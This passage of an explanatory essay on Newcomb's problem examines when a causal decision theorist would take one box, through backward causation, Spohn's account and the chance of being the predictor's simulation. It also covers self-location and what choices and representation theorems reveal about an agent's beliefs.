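The argument about responsibility is not decisive, because the player might be responsible for the death without having caused it, a reply Schmidt himself mentions. He also answers the objection that the prediction and the choice merely share a common cause. In a deterministic universe, he says, any two events share an earlier cause, so the objection would rule out all causation. But ordinary causes lie on the path between the earlier state and the effect. When someone strikes a match, the earlier state of the world leads to the flame through the striking. In Schmidt's story, the path from the particles to the writing on the cheque does not go through the player's choice, which comes a day later. Neal says the scenario contains no backward causation in what he takes to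 be the ordinary sense.

Schmidt has a better answer to the worry that influence on the past would lead to contradictions, such as someone preventing his own birth. The player's influence reaches back at most 24 hours, but the dwarfs need at least 24 hours and a minute to produce any effect that humans can notice, so nobody can learn the prediction in time to defy it.

A causal agent that shares Schmidt's view of causation has a net causal credence of 1 in this game, and leaves the cheque because it expects to gain £999,000 more by doing so. One that shares Neal's view has a net causal credence of 0 and takes the cheque, even if it agrees with the first agent about every physical detail of the story.

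### Crystal balls and time travellers

A predictor could also have a crystal ball in which future events cause present images. If it fills the boxes according to what it sees, the agent's choice causes their contents, and CDT recommends taking one box.

Cases are harder when the agent itself has such information about the consequences of its choice. *Decision and foreknowledge* defines foreknowledge as knowledge of future events that is caused by those events. Lewis thought such cases were much more problematic for decision theory than Newcomb problems. Christopher Hitchcock, whose 2016 work on causal models covers crystal balls and time travellers, proposed a decision theory that differs from orthodox CDT only when the agent has foreknowledge. *Decision and foreknowledge* instead defends a version of CDT on which foreknowledge poses no new threat.

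Knowledge of the past raises a similar difficulty for time travellers. Hitchcock discusses Andy Egan's example of someone who could travel back to prevent the fire at the library of Alexandria. The traveller may think the trip would save the library, but also knows from history that the library was lost. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent can believe that its choice affects the prediction and the contents of the opaque box without knowing what either of them is.

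### Taking one box without backward causation

Spohn rejects backward causation as absurd but still argues that a causal agent should take one box. His argument uses causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the usual graph of Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction each have an arrow to the payoff, but no arrow connects them to each other. Spohn adds a separate node for the agent's decision, meaning the state of belief, desire and intention that produces the act.

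In Eells's earlier graph, some prior factor influences both the decision and the prediction, so by his tickle defence a self-aware agent should take both boxes. In Spohn's graph, the decision itself causes both the act and the prediction, so deciding on one box is a way of getting the million even though all the arrows run forward in time.

Spohn illustrates the difference with smoking. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. According to CDT, someone with the desire may as well smoke. If smoking is still harmless but the desire itself causes cancer, a rational person has a reason not to have the desire, and so not to smoke.

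His other comparison is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers 10,000 dollars to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day, whether or not they then drink it. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness. Spohn thinks that a rational person would firmly resolve to drink it, collect the money and then drink. But the scientist asks for an early decision, whereas in Newcomb's problem the agent may not have heard of the boxes until after the predictor has filled them. Spohn replies that the agent may have been committed to one box all along, simply by being rational, and that deliberating only reveals this commitment. He compares the commitment to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which people hold without having considered the question. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

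Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and come to a quite different conclusion. This is a strong objection to Spohn's account as general advice, because an agent that could still argue itself into either choice in front of the boxes had not yet decided when the predictor acted. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* replies to Spohn by justifying one-boxing differently, using causal models that also include non-causal knowledge.

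But an agent may believe that Spohn's suggestion is true of itself. Suppose it treats its decision as the thing it is evaluating, and gives credence 0.01 to having made that decision before the prediction. Suppose it also thinks that, in that case, the predictor would detect the decision nine times in ten, whichever it was. Its net causal credence is again 0.008, which is enough for it to take one box at the standard prizes. It could still truthfully say that it gives backward causation no credence at all. So could an agent that thinks the predictor may be simulating it, since that influence would also run forward in time.

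Terence Horgan's 1981 case for one box is about counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Price and Liu quote an example from Dummett in which a psychologist has put either £10 or £1,000 in each of two boxes. Smith opens both and gets £20. He defends his choice by saying that if he had opened only one, he would have got no more than £10. Jones answers that if Smith had opened only one, the psychologist would have put £1,000 in each. Jones is using a backtracking counterfactual, which involves supposing a different choice and inferring a different past from it.

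According to Price and Liu, Horgan argued that causal theorists defend taking both boxes by pointing out that an agent who chose otherwise would have done worse, but that these theorists have no non-circular reason to prefer this kind of conditional to the backtracking kind. An agent who put backtracking conditionals into Gibbard and Harper's formula would get the same figures as an evidential agent. But she would be a causal agent by Lewis's formula only if she also believed that her choice influenced the prediction. Price and Liu think Horgan missed the stronger move of claiming that Jones's conditional does describe a causal influence.

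### Whether the belief is reasonable and whether the agent holds it

Mackie agreed that causal dependence, not probability, matters in Newcomb's problem. Schmidt quotes him as saying that one could defend taking one box by assuming that the player can bring about the past, but that this assumption is "extravagant". Schmidt complains that Mackie gives no argument for his view that nothing the player does can affect what is in the box.

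Neal reports that McKay (2004) considered backward causation more sympathetically. She asked whether someone facing a perfectly accurate predictor might have reason to think that their actions influence what the predictor apparently did earlier. She eventually decided that backward causation raises too many new problems, and turned to the possibility of cheating.

Belief in cheating has the same effect on a causal agent as belief in backward causation. If someone can remove the money after seeing the agent choose, the million is there if and only if the agent takes one box. Credence in cheating and credence in backward causation therefore add up. An agent that gives 0.0008 to cheating and 0.0007 to backward causation has a net causal credence of 0.0015, so it takes one box, although neither credence would be enough alone.

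These objections are reasons to give backward causation little credence, or to deny that a case involving it is still Newcomb's problem. They do not show that a reasonable person's net causal credence must be below 0.001, since an extravagant hypothesis can still deserve one chance in 500, or show what any particular agent believes. An agent with badly mistaken views about physics can apply CDT perfectly and take one box because it is wrong about what it can affect. Its choice therefore does not show that it follows EDT.

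In *Thought experiment 14* (2025), David Edmonds explains why he stopped favouring two boxes, a choice he had long supported and had defended in the Guardian in 2016 against the philosopher Arif Ahmed. He had assumed that causes must come before their effects. After conversations with Huw Price, he came to think that our best understanding of quantum mechanics requires backward causation, or is at least compatible with it, and that the case for two boxes therefore fails.

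This is a large step, since the possibility of backward causation in physics does not show that picking up a box can affect what somebody did earlier. But the reason he gives for changing his mind is about what a choice can affect, not how an agent should rank its acts. Someone who had always followed CDT could make the same switch once their net causal credence rose above 0.001.

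## When does a causal agent take one box because it may be a simulation?

A causal agent can take one box without believing that its choice affects the past. It may think that it could be a simulation the predictor is running to make its forecast. If so, the predictor has not yet filled the real boxes and will fill them according to what the simulation chooses, so the choice influences their contents forward in time.

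The argument assumes that the predictor forecasts a person's choice very accurately by running a simulated copy of her, detailed enough to be conscious and to think the same thoughts. The copy seems to see the same two boxes, so someone deliberating in front of them cannot tell whether she is the real participant or the copy. If she is the copy, her taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the real box.

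CDT can already handle this kind of uncertainty. Someone who writes to a committee in support of a friend may not know whether it has already met. Her letter can help only if it hasn't, so she multiplies the possible benefit by her credence that she is in time. The person in front of the boxes is also unsure whether the event she wants to influence has happened yet.

### How the argument developed

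David Lewis, whose formula for CDT is the standard one, described this kind of predictor but did not conclude that it could give a causal agent a reason to take one box. Neal quotes a 1979 paper in which Lewis called simulation the predictive process "par excellence". To find out whether he would take his thousand, Lewis wrote, someone could make a replica of him, put it in a replica of his predicament and see what it did. He said that an atom-for-atom copy in flesh and blood would do well. He did not ask how he could know that he was not the replica.

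Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, recalls that the journal *Mind* rejected a paper he wrote on the idea some twenty years earlier. Others reached it independently. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed it on his blog in November 2005, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, as a solution he thought nobody had discussed. He wrote that it let him take one box while still believing that the future doesn't affect the past. A blogger calling himself Count Iblis posted a similar argument a month later.

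In 2006, Neal used the argument to warn against fantastic thought experiments. He argued that people accept a nearly perfect predictor because we all predict one another's actions every day, and then reason as if nothing else about the world had changed. He thought philosophers had overlooked how the predictor makes its predictions. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, credits Neal with discovering the argument independently and describes the real and simulated choosers as "tethered together" by common interests. The early versions of the argument are informal, but in August 2026 Neal worked out what each decision rule recommends.

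### What CDT recommends

Neal's table shows how many dollars the real participant receives. This assumes that the chooser wants the real participant to do well, whether she is that participant or the simulation.

| | Chooser is real, copy took one box | Chooser is real, copy took two | Chooser is the copy, real participant takes one | Chooser is the copy, real participant takes two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
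| Chooser takes one box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Chooser takes two boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Lead of one box | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by a thousand dollars if the chooser is real, whatever the copy did, but taking one box is better by a million if she is the copy, whatever the real participant does. Neither act is better in both cases, so the usual dominance argument for taking both boxes fails.

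A causal agent has to weigh the two possibilities by its self-locating credence, which is its credence about who or where it is. Write s for its credence that it is the copy. Then

U(one box) − U(two boxes) = s × M − (1 − s) × K

If the agent thinks it equally likely to be real or simulated, the expected value of taking one box is higher by 500,000 − 500 = 499,500 dollars. The two acts are equally good when the agent's credence that it is simulated, s, equals K/(M + K), which is about 0.000999 at the standard prizes. If the opaque box could hold only 10,000 dollars, the agent would need a credence above about 0.091 to prefer one box, and with 2,000 dollars, above one third.

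For a causal agent that believes in backward causation, the threshold was slightly higher, at K/M. This agent is certain to give up the thousand dollars if it takes one box. An agent that may be a copy gives them up only if it is real, because a copy's choice doesn't affect what happens to the transparent box.

Neal gives a second derivation for a chooser who thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. She can average the payoffs from those two possibilities. If the other chooser takes one box, she can expect $1,000,000 from taking one and $500,500 from taking both. If the other chooser takes both, she can expect $500,500 from taking one and $1,000 from taking both. Taking one box is better by $499,500 in either case, so it dominates on the averaged payoffs.

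### Why EDT recommends the same act

An evidential agent treats its choice as evidence of what the other chooser does. Let R be the probability that the two choose alike. At even credence, the values are

V(one box) = R × M + (1 − R) × (M + K)/2

V(two boxes) = R × K + (1 − R) × (M + K)/2

If the simulation and the real participant both take one box, the real participant gets M, and if both take two, she gets K. If they choose differently, she gets M + K if she took two boxes and nothing if she took one, and the average of these payoffs is the same whichever act the agent considers. Taking one box is therefore worth R × (M − K) more than taking two. With R = 0.99, taking one box is worth 995,005 dollars and taking two is worth 5,995, a difference of 989,010.

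If an evidential agent and a causal agent each think they are as likely to be the copy as the real participant, both take one box whenever M is greater than K, and both take two whenever M is smaller. An experimenter therefore cannot tell these agents apart by changing the prizes, as one might hope to do in the standard problem.

EDT and CDT still differ about how much better it is to take one box. Under EDT the advantage grows with the simulation's accuracy, R, while under CDT it is 499,500 dollars at any accuracy. Neal explains that a causal agent counts only the effect of its own choice, whereas an evidential agent also counts its choice as evidence that the other chooser has probably done the same. When R is one half, the choice provides no such evidence, so the two advantages are equal. He adds that the causal figure is less odd than it looks, because there are two choosers. If both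 take one box instead of two, the total gain is twice 499,500, or 999,000 dollars.

With uneven credences, CDT and EDT can again require different choices. Suppose the possible prize is 5,000 dollars, R is 0.99, and the agent's credence that it is the copy is only 0.1. Under CDT, the agent should take both boxes, because the expected payoff is higher by 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 5,000 = 400 dollars. Under EDT, it should take one box, because the expected payoff is higher by 3,912 dollars.

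### Whether an accurate predictor needs a conscious copy

The argument assumes that the predictor works by simulation. Neal thinks an accuracy of, say, 0.9999 would require it. Someone's choice may depend on whether she happens to remember something while deliberating, or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. To foresee such things, the predictor would have to measure her brain in great detail and simulate both her thoughts and the room around her.

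Aaronson makes the point with a chooser who remembers a summer camp counsellor scolding him for hiding candy bars. The chooser counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because the number is odd. A predictor that foresaw this would have to know about the camp. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete" because anyone who could predict this one choice could predict everything else about you.

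One of Aaronson's readers objected that the predictor has to forecast only a single choice, which might involve a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that people can base the choice on any memory or feeling they like. Another reader doubted this because people have limited computing power. Aaronson then made the more modest claim that the predictor must reproduce whatever the choice might be sensitive to, at least at the moment of choosing.

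In most cases, a predictor may not need to simulate the chooser. A philosopher who has defended two-boxing in print for thirty years is easy to predict without a copy, and few people decide by counting letters. A predictor can also do fairly well by sorting people into categories, without creating a second chooser. The argument that the agent may be a simulation is strongest when the predictor is almost never wrong about anybody, including people who change their minds in front of the boxes.

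Such a predictor may be physically impossible, because quantum mechanics does not allow anyone to copy the exact state of a brain without disturbing it. Neal suspects that thinking depends on coarser features, so a close copy is possible in principle, but he expects that some people would quite often choose differently from their copies. The predictor would also have to finish its simulation before the real participant began to deliberate. Neal suggests that a predictor whose computer was too slow could slow down time for the participant by keeping her in a strong gravitational field.

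The copy must also be conscious, or at least the chooser must be unable to rule out being the copy. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. Someone who rejects functionalism may think that a perfect simulation would be a "zombie", which behaves like a person but experiences nothing. She would then conclude from her own experiences that she is not the simulation. Neal thinks that she should in that case treat the predictor like one that uses categories, and take both boxes. Lewis's flesh-and-blood replica avoids this objection, since someone can doubt that computers are conscious without doubting that an atom-for-atom duplicate of a person would be.

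The physicist Patrick Hayden has suggested another way to get a forecast without a copy. According to FQXi's *Outside the Box*, he applied counterfactual quantum computation, a method of learning what a computation would produce without running it. The predictor could then know the simulation's result without creating a second consciousness, and the original puzzle would return.

These are good reasons to doubt that any given predictor has a conscious copy of the agent. But a causal agent can share these doubts and still take one box. Suppose it gives credence 0.1 to the predictor using a detailed simulation, and credence 0.1 to such a simulation being conscious. Its credence that a conscious copy exists is then 0.01. If it divides this equally between being the copy and being the original, s is 0.005, and the expected payoff of taking one box is 5,000 − 995 = 4,005 dollars higher than that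 of taking both.

### How likely the agent is to be the copy

Neal argues that the chooser should give equal credence to being the real participant and being the copy, because nothing the chooser knows favours either. He considers only choosers who are sure that the predictor uses simulation. For a chooser who merely suspects it, the right credence depends on an unresolved question about self-location, which philosophers usually discuss through the Sleeping Beauty problem.

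In that problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, wake her on Monday and put her back to sleep. If a fair coin lands tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Some philosophers think her credence in heads when she wakes should still be one half, because she has learned nothing new. Others, including Neal, think it should be one third, because tails produces twice as many awakenings.

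An agent that may have a copy is in a similar position, because if the copy exists there are two episodes of deliberation instead of one. Suppose the agent starts with credence 0.01 that the predictor makes a conscious copy. If it reasons like those who answer one half, it keeps that credence and splits it equally between being the original and being the copy, so s is 0.005. If it reasons like those who answer one third, it counts the fact that it is deliberating as evidence for the copy, so s is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. At the standard prizes, a causal agent that reasons the first way takes one box if its initial credence in a copy is more than about 0.002, and one that reasons the second way does so if that credence is more than 0.001.

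Neal sets aside a more worrying possibility, that there is no real participant and nobody will receive any money. This alone would not change a causal agent's choice, because neither act is better if nobody will be paid. The choice then depends on how the agent divides its remaining credence between being the real participant and being a copy whose choice will matter to a real one.

### Whether the agent can be told that it is real

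One objection is that the agent might find out whether it is a simulation. Aaronson imagines someone who pinches herself to prove that she is real, and replies that the copy would do the same and feel the same. Readers of Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* asked what the copy would find when it opened the box. One answered that the predictor already knows what it needs by then, so it can end the simulation. Someone holding the money can conclude that she is real, but only after she has chosen.

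The organisers could also tell the participant that she is real. Suppose they only tell the truth, so the copy hears no announcement and works out that it is the copy. If both choosers follow CDT and care about the real participant, the copy takes one box and the real participant takes both. She leaves with $1,001,000, and the predictor is wrong, because the copy it simulated was in a different situation from hers. To stay accurate, the predictor must make the same announcement to the copy, even though it is false. A chooser who understands this learns nothing from hearing the announcement.

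One of Aaronson's readers proposed a similar plan, in which the simulation takes one box so that the real person can take both. But nobody can follow this plan without knowing whether she is the simulation or the real person.

A participant may nevertheless believe what she is told. CDT recommends that she take both boxes if she is more than about 99.9 per cent sure that she is real and thinks her choice has no other influence on the prediction.

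### Whether the copy cares about the real participant

Neal expects the simulated copy to stop existing soon after it chooses, whatever it does, so it will never spend the money. A copy that cares only about itself therefore has nothing to gain from either act. A selfish chooser who doesn't know whether she is real or the copy should decide as if she were real, because only then does her choice affect anything she wants. EDT then recommends one box and CDT recommends two, just as in the standard problem.

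Neal finds such selfishness bizarre, because the copy's thoughts are almost identical to the real participant's and the copy can never be sure that it isn't her. He even doubts that the attitude is coherent. People change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me", and not about people who closely resemble her, would have no reason to care about her own future self.

This last argument is weaker than the rest of his case. A selfish person can say that she cares about her future self because she will become that person, whereas the copy shares the real participant's past but will not become the real participant. An agent with this view is not obviously confused, and if it follows CDT, it takes both boxes even when it is almost certain that it is the copy.

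In 2006, Neal mentioned a motive that avoids the difficulty. A chooser who always intended to give the money to a good cause does not care who hands it over. Aaronson assumes that the aim is to maximise the earnings of the person in the real world. The usual stipulation that the agent cares only about money does not specify whose money counts.

The copy needs to care only slightly about the real participant for CDT to recommend one box. Suppose that a chooser who is the copy values each dollar the real participant receives at a fraction w of a dollar of her own. The expected value of taking one box then exceeds that of taking both by s × w × M − (1 − s) × K. At even credence (s = 0.5) and with the standard prizes, CDT recommends one box if w is greater than 0.001. If she would care about the real participant a hundredth as much as about herself, taking one box has the higher expected value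 by 4,500 dollars.

### Several imperfect simulations

A predictor that could not simulate people perfectly might run several simulations, with random variations, and predict the majority's choice. Neal analyses the case of three simulations. All the choosers, real and simulated, know the method, and each takes one box with the same probability p. The predictor puts the million in the box if at least two of the three simulations take one box, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The real participant's expected payoff is highest when p is about 0.99983. It is then eight cents more than the 1,000,000 dollars they would get if everyone always took one box.

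The gain is tiny, but it comes from a fact that matters to a causal agent. With three copies, a single copy's choice changes the prediction only if the other two disagree. The chooser has credence 3/4 that she is one of the copies and 1/4 that she is real. If each of the other choosers takes one box with probability p, then

U(one box) − U(two boxes) = 3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × M − 1/4 × K

| Probability that each other chooser takes one box | Better act under CDT, and its lead in dollars |
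|---|---|
| 0.9 | One box, by 134,750 |
| 0.99 | One box, by 14,600 |
| 0.9999 | Two boxes, by 100 |
| 1 | Two boxes, by 250 |

An agent that thinks it is three times as likely to be a copy as to be real should still take both boxes if it is certain that the others will each take one. If it is a copy, the other two copies have already secured the million, and if it is real, it gains a thousand dollars. It should also take both if it is certain that the others all will, because its own choice then can't produce a majority for one box. Believing that it is probably a simulation therefore gives a causal agent reason to take one box only if it also thinks that its choice has some chance of changing the prediction, which is guaranteed when there is a single copy.

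At Neal's best value of p, the two acts are equally good, so a chooser has no reason to regret whatever her randomising device picks. If she considered a slightly higher p, taking two boxes would become the better act, giving her a reason to lower p again. EDT gives the same figures because Neal assumes that a chooser's evidence about the other choosers is the probability she sets, not the act her device picks. Aaronson, replying to a reader, had described the real and simulated choosers as "the same" person. Neal concludes that it is a mistake to think of them as one person who necessarily makes a single choice.

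### Whether this is still Newcomb's problem

A defender of two boxes can object that the argument no longer addresses Newcomb's problem, which stipulates that the predictor acts before the agent deliberates. A chooser who may be the simulated copy cannot be sure of that. Neal accepts that this may violate one of his own conditions, that participants know everything about the set-up except the prediction. But he thinks anyone who insists on the condition has to rule out nearly perfect predictors, since he sees no way for one to work without simulating the agent. The strong intuition in favour of one box when the predictor is almost never wrong would then be about an impossible case. If simulations are allowed, CDT also recommends taking one box. Neal argues that the intuition doesn't count against CDT in either case.

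Neal's dilemma depends on his claim that only simulation could predict so accurately. In 2006, Neal conceded that there might be some other mechanism, but thought that people who present the problem as a paradox should at least hint at what it is. This is a fair demand of someone who uses the problem to criticise CDT, but it does not show what an agent in front of the boxes believes, because an agent can accept that the predictor is accurate without having a theory of how it works.

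Neal also answers the argument that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise taking both. He says that the chooser may be in a simulation that doesn't include the friend, and that if the friend is there and understands the situation, he will advise taking one box. But this holds only if the friend is as uncertain as the chooser about whether they are in a simulation. A friend who knew he was looking at the real boxes and advising the real participant would still tell her to take both.

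### Participants that can be copied exactly

The physical obstacles largely disappear if the participant is a computer program. Neal points out that a predictor could copy the program's state and run the copy on a faster computer. If the program's surroundings were also artificial, with no video or other outside input, the prediction would be perfect.

He warns against applying his conclusions to this case. The standard problem is about how human beings should choose, and he isn't sure the right choice is the same for a program. One difficulty is whether two computers running the same program on the same inputs produce two conscious beings or one. If the answer is two, he asks whether a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch errors also produces two. If the answer is one, he asks whether a barely perceptible difference in the colours of the two environments is enough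 to make a second.

Whether the simulated agent and the real one are one being or two may affect how strongly CDT favours one box without affecting which act it favours. If they are two beings who both care about the payoff, and each thinks it is equally likely to be either one, each would find taking one box better by 499,500 dollars. If there is only one being, whose single decision both fills the box and collects the money, taking one box yields a million dollars and taking two yields a thousand, a difference of 999,000.

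Aaronson thinks copyable minds raise a more general problem, because nobody has a settled account of how an agent should choose or predict its experiences when it knows it is one of several exact copies. Some people reply that a program does what its code determines, but he objects that this doesn't help an agent that wants to know what to expect. He sees no way to avoid such difficulties unless something in physics prevents minds from being copied perfectly, but he adds that the difficulties aren't evidence of such a barrier.

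A program that follows CDT need not settle these questions before it chooses. To take one box, it needs some credence that its output is the one the predictor will use, and it must value what happens afterwards outside the simulation. If it is certain that it is the deployed program and that its choice cannot influence the prediction, it takes both boxes, even if an exact duplicate has just run.

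## What do choices alone reveal about an agent's beliefs and its rule?

An agent's choices between the boxes can show how strongly it connects its act with the million, but not whether it thinks the act is evidence of the million or a cause of it. At the standard prizes, taking one box shows only that the agent's conditional difference (if it follows EDT) or net causal credence (if it follows CDT) is above 0.001. An experimenter who varies the prizes can measure this number much more precisely, but she still won't know which of the two quantities it is.

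### The switching ratio

Suppose the experimenter keeps the possible prize M at a million dollars and varies the sure prize K, with the predictor making a new forecast each time. The agent takes one box when K is small and both boxes when K is large enough. Its switching ratio is the value of K/M at which it changes. If the experimenter halves the remaining range with each choice, ten choices are enough to find a ratio between 0 and 1 to within 0.001.

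An evidential agent takes one box as long as its conditional difference is greater than K/M, and a causal agent does so as long as its net causal credence is greater than K/M. Each agent's switching ratio therefore equals the number it compares with K/M. So an agent that switches when K reaches 800,000 dollars may be either an evidential agent that thinks the predictor is 90 per cent accurate, since 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, or a causal agent with a net causal credence of 0.8.

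Even an experimenter who knew the agent's rule could not work out all its beliefs from the ratio. An evidential agent with a ratio of 0.8 might give the million a probability of 0.9 if it takes one box and 0.1 if it takes two, or 1 and 0.2. If an agent takes both boxes however small K is, its ratio is zero or negative. The experimenter can measure a negative ratio by charging for the second box instead of putting money in it. An agent with a conditional difference of −0.2 would pay up to 200,000 dollars to take both.

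A third explanation is that the agent thinks it might be the predictor's simulation. A causal agent with credence s that it is the simulation has a switching ratio of s/(1 − s), so a ratio of 0.8 also fits a causal agent with s of about 0.44. A ratio above 1 would be a sign of such a belief, because an agent that wants only the money and is sure it is the real participant never gives up a sure prize for a smaller uncertain one.

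These interpretations assume that utility is proportional to money. Suppose an evidential agent with R = 0.9 has utility equal to the square root of its winnings. It switches at about 729,000 dollars, and an experimenter who assumed proportional utility would conclude that R was about 0.865. The experimenter could avoid this error by paying the agent in tickets for a lottery with a single prize, because an agent that maximises expected utility values every ticket equally.

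The agent's beliefs must also stay the same as the stakes change. An agent might expect almost everyone to take both boxes when the sure prize is $700,000, and so suspect that the predictor forecasts two boxes for everybody. The agent's conditional difference would then be smaller than at the standard prizes, and the switching ratio would reflect only its beliefs near the switching point.

### Why every evidential agent has a causal twin

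The experimenter could also set a separate payoff for each combination of act and contents, which would let her measure two numbers instead of one. For an evidential agent, these are the probabilities of the million given each act. For a causal agent, they are its credence that the million would be there if it took one box and its credence that it would be there if it took two. She still could not tell which rule the agent follows, and the same is true of any decision with a fixed list of acts and states.

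For every evidential agent, there is a causal agent that assigns each act the same expected utility as the evidential agent does, whatever the payoffs. The proof is elementary and may well have been published before, but it does not come from any of the works discussed here.

Treat a dependency hypothesis as a function g that gives, for each act, the state that would obtain if the agent performed that act. Take an evidential agent with conditional probabilities P(S | A) for the acts A₁ to Aₙ. Let its causal twin give each function the credence

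Q(g) = P(g(A₁) | A₁) × P(g(A₂) | A₂) × … × P(g(Aₙ) | Aₙ)

These credences add up to 1. Summing the products over all the functions is the same as multiplying n separate sums, one for each act, and each of those sums covers every state and equals 1. Now consider only the functions that give state S for a particular act A. Each of their products contains the factor P(S | A), and the factors for the other acts again sum to 1. The twin's total credence that S would obtain if it did A is therefore P(S | A), and

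U(A) = Σ Q(g) × u(A, g(A)) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S) = V(A)

The first sum is over functions and the second over states. The definition of Q does not include the payoffs u, so whatever the payoffs are, the two agents rank the acts in the same order and by the same margins.

In Newcomb's problem there are two acts and two states, so there are four functions. For an evidential agent with R = 0.9, the causal twin has these credences:

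| Dependency hypothesis | Product | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| The million is there whatever the agent does | 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.09 |
| The box is empty whatever the agent does | 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.09 |
| The million is there if and only if the agent takes one box | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The million is there if and only if the agent takes two | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.01 |

The twin's net causal credence is 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.8. It values taking one box at (0.09 + 0.81) × 1,000,000 = 900,000 dollars and taking both at (0.09 + 0.01) × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000 dollars. The evidential agent assigns the same values.

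The product rule gives one twin, but there are others. One is a causal agent with credence 0.8 that the million is there if and only if it takes one box, 0.1 that the box is full regardless, and 0.1 that it is empty regardless. Another causal agent has credence 0.9 that the million is there if and only if it takes one box and 0.1 that it is there if and only if it takes two. This last agent is certain that its choice makes a difference, whereas the previous one thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it makes none. These agents would make the same choices whatever the payoffs for these acts and states.

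The construction also works in the other direction. Any causal agent assigns the same expected utilities as an evidential agent whose conditional probability P(S | A) equals the causal agent's credence that S would obtain if it did A. For example, suppose a causal agent has credence 0.1 that the million is there if and only if it takes one box, 0.45 that the box is full regardless, and 0.45 that the box is empty regardless. The matching evidential agent thinks the predictor is 55 per cent accurate. Both agents value one box at 550,000 dollars and two boxes at 451,000.

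The states must include everything that affects the payoff. If the agent may be a simulation, for instance, the states must specify what the real participant does.

### Results that recover causal beliefs from preferences

Several researchers have proved that an agent's preferences can reveal its causal beliefs. They typically use a representation theorem, which shows that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility with particular beliefs and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) note in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that philosophers often take such theorems to characterise what degrees of belief and utilities are.

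The main results about causal beliefs come from Halpern and Piermont's *Subjective Causality* (2024), Schenone's *Causality* (2018), and Ellis and Thysen's *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2022). All three papers start by treating acts as interventions, that is, as set from outside, so their results do not conflict with the existence of twins.

| Work | What the researcher observes | What this reveals | What the researcher assumes |
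|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Piermont | Preferences over interventions, including conditional ones | A causal model, probabilities and utilities | The agent ranks interventions by the expected utility of their results |
| Schenone | Preferences over pairs of an intervention and a bet | A unique graph of which variables cause which | The agent maximises expected utility when it bets after an intervention |
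| Ellis and Thysen | How often the agent takes each action after seeing different datasets | The outcome it cares about and the parts of its causal graph that affect its predictions | Its most frequent action has the highest expected utility when treated as an intervention |

Halpern and Piermont infer what an agent thinks an intervention would do from which further interventions it treats as redundant. Suppose that a central banker is indifferent between setting the interest rate at 5 per cent and setting it at 5 per cent while also setting unemployment at 6 per cent. If she cares about unemployment, she must think that the interest rate alone would bring it to 6 per cent. If she does not care whether unemployment is 5 or 6 per cent, her indifference does not show which of the two she expects. Their theorem therefore yields a unique causal model only under an extra axiom, which requires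 that exactly one value of each variable be redundant by this test. They apply the test separately to each full description of the circumstances.

A simplified version of the test shows how a researcher's conclusion about an agent's beliefs depends on the rule the researcher assumes. An evidential agent that fully trusts a perfect predictor would be indifferent between taking one box and taking one box while someone ensures that the million is in it. A researcher who assumed that the agent followed CDT would conclude that it thought taking one box caused the million to be there, even though the agent might be certain that its choice had no influence.

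In Schenone's framework, an agent believes that education causes earnings if intervening to change someone's education, with every other variable held fixed, would change how the agent bets on that person's earnings. Schenone contrasts intervention with observation. An agent who learns that Mr Kane earned a college degree can infer something about his ability and may bet on high earnings partly for that reason, but the agent could not make this inference after forcing him to get the degree.

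The same contrast limits what bets could reveal in Newcomb's problem. An agent that trusts the predictor and has just taken one box will bet on finding the million, whether it follows EDT or CDT, because its choice is evidence that the million is there. Its bets would reveal a belief in causal influence only if it regarded the choice as forced from outside. Schenone's axioms are norms for an econometrician's statistical model, and he says that whether people obey them is a separate question.

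Ellis and Thysen need less control over the variables, since their agent chooses only its own action. They imagine a doctor who uses data on plaques and tangles, two features of patients' brains, to choose between two treatments for Alzheimer's disease. Patients almost always end up without plaques after one treatment and with plaques after the other. In the data, 50 per cent of patients without plaques are healthy, compared with 40 per cent of those with plaques. But among patients with tangles, and also among patients without tangles, those with plaques are more likely to be healthy.

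A doctor who thinks the treatments affect tangles as well as plaques predicts that 50 per cent of patients will be healthy under the first treatment and 40 per cent under the second. A doctor who thinks that tangles influenced which treatment past patients received adjusts for this and predicts the reverse. The doctors have the same data and the same goal, so if both follow CDT, their different prescriptions reveal their different causal beliefs. A researcher who observes a doctor's choices across many datasets can work out which variables she adjusts for and the shortest causal paths she thinks lead from the treatment to health. A longer path that a shorter one makes redundant doesn't affect her predictions, so her choices cannot reveal it.

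An evidential doctor who thought her own prescriptions were no different from those in the data would simply compare 50 per cent with 40 per cent and prescribe the first treatment, even if she thought that tangles had influenced past prescriptions. A researcher who assumed she followed CDT would then attribute the other doctor's causal beliefs to her.

In *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019) explicitly treat actions as interventions. They extend a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage to agents that do not know which causal model is true. Their agent spreads its credence over causal models, much as Lewis's causal agent spreads its credence over dependency hypotheses.

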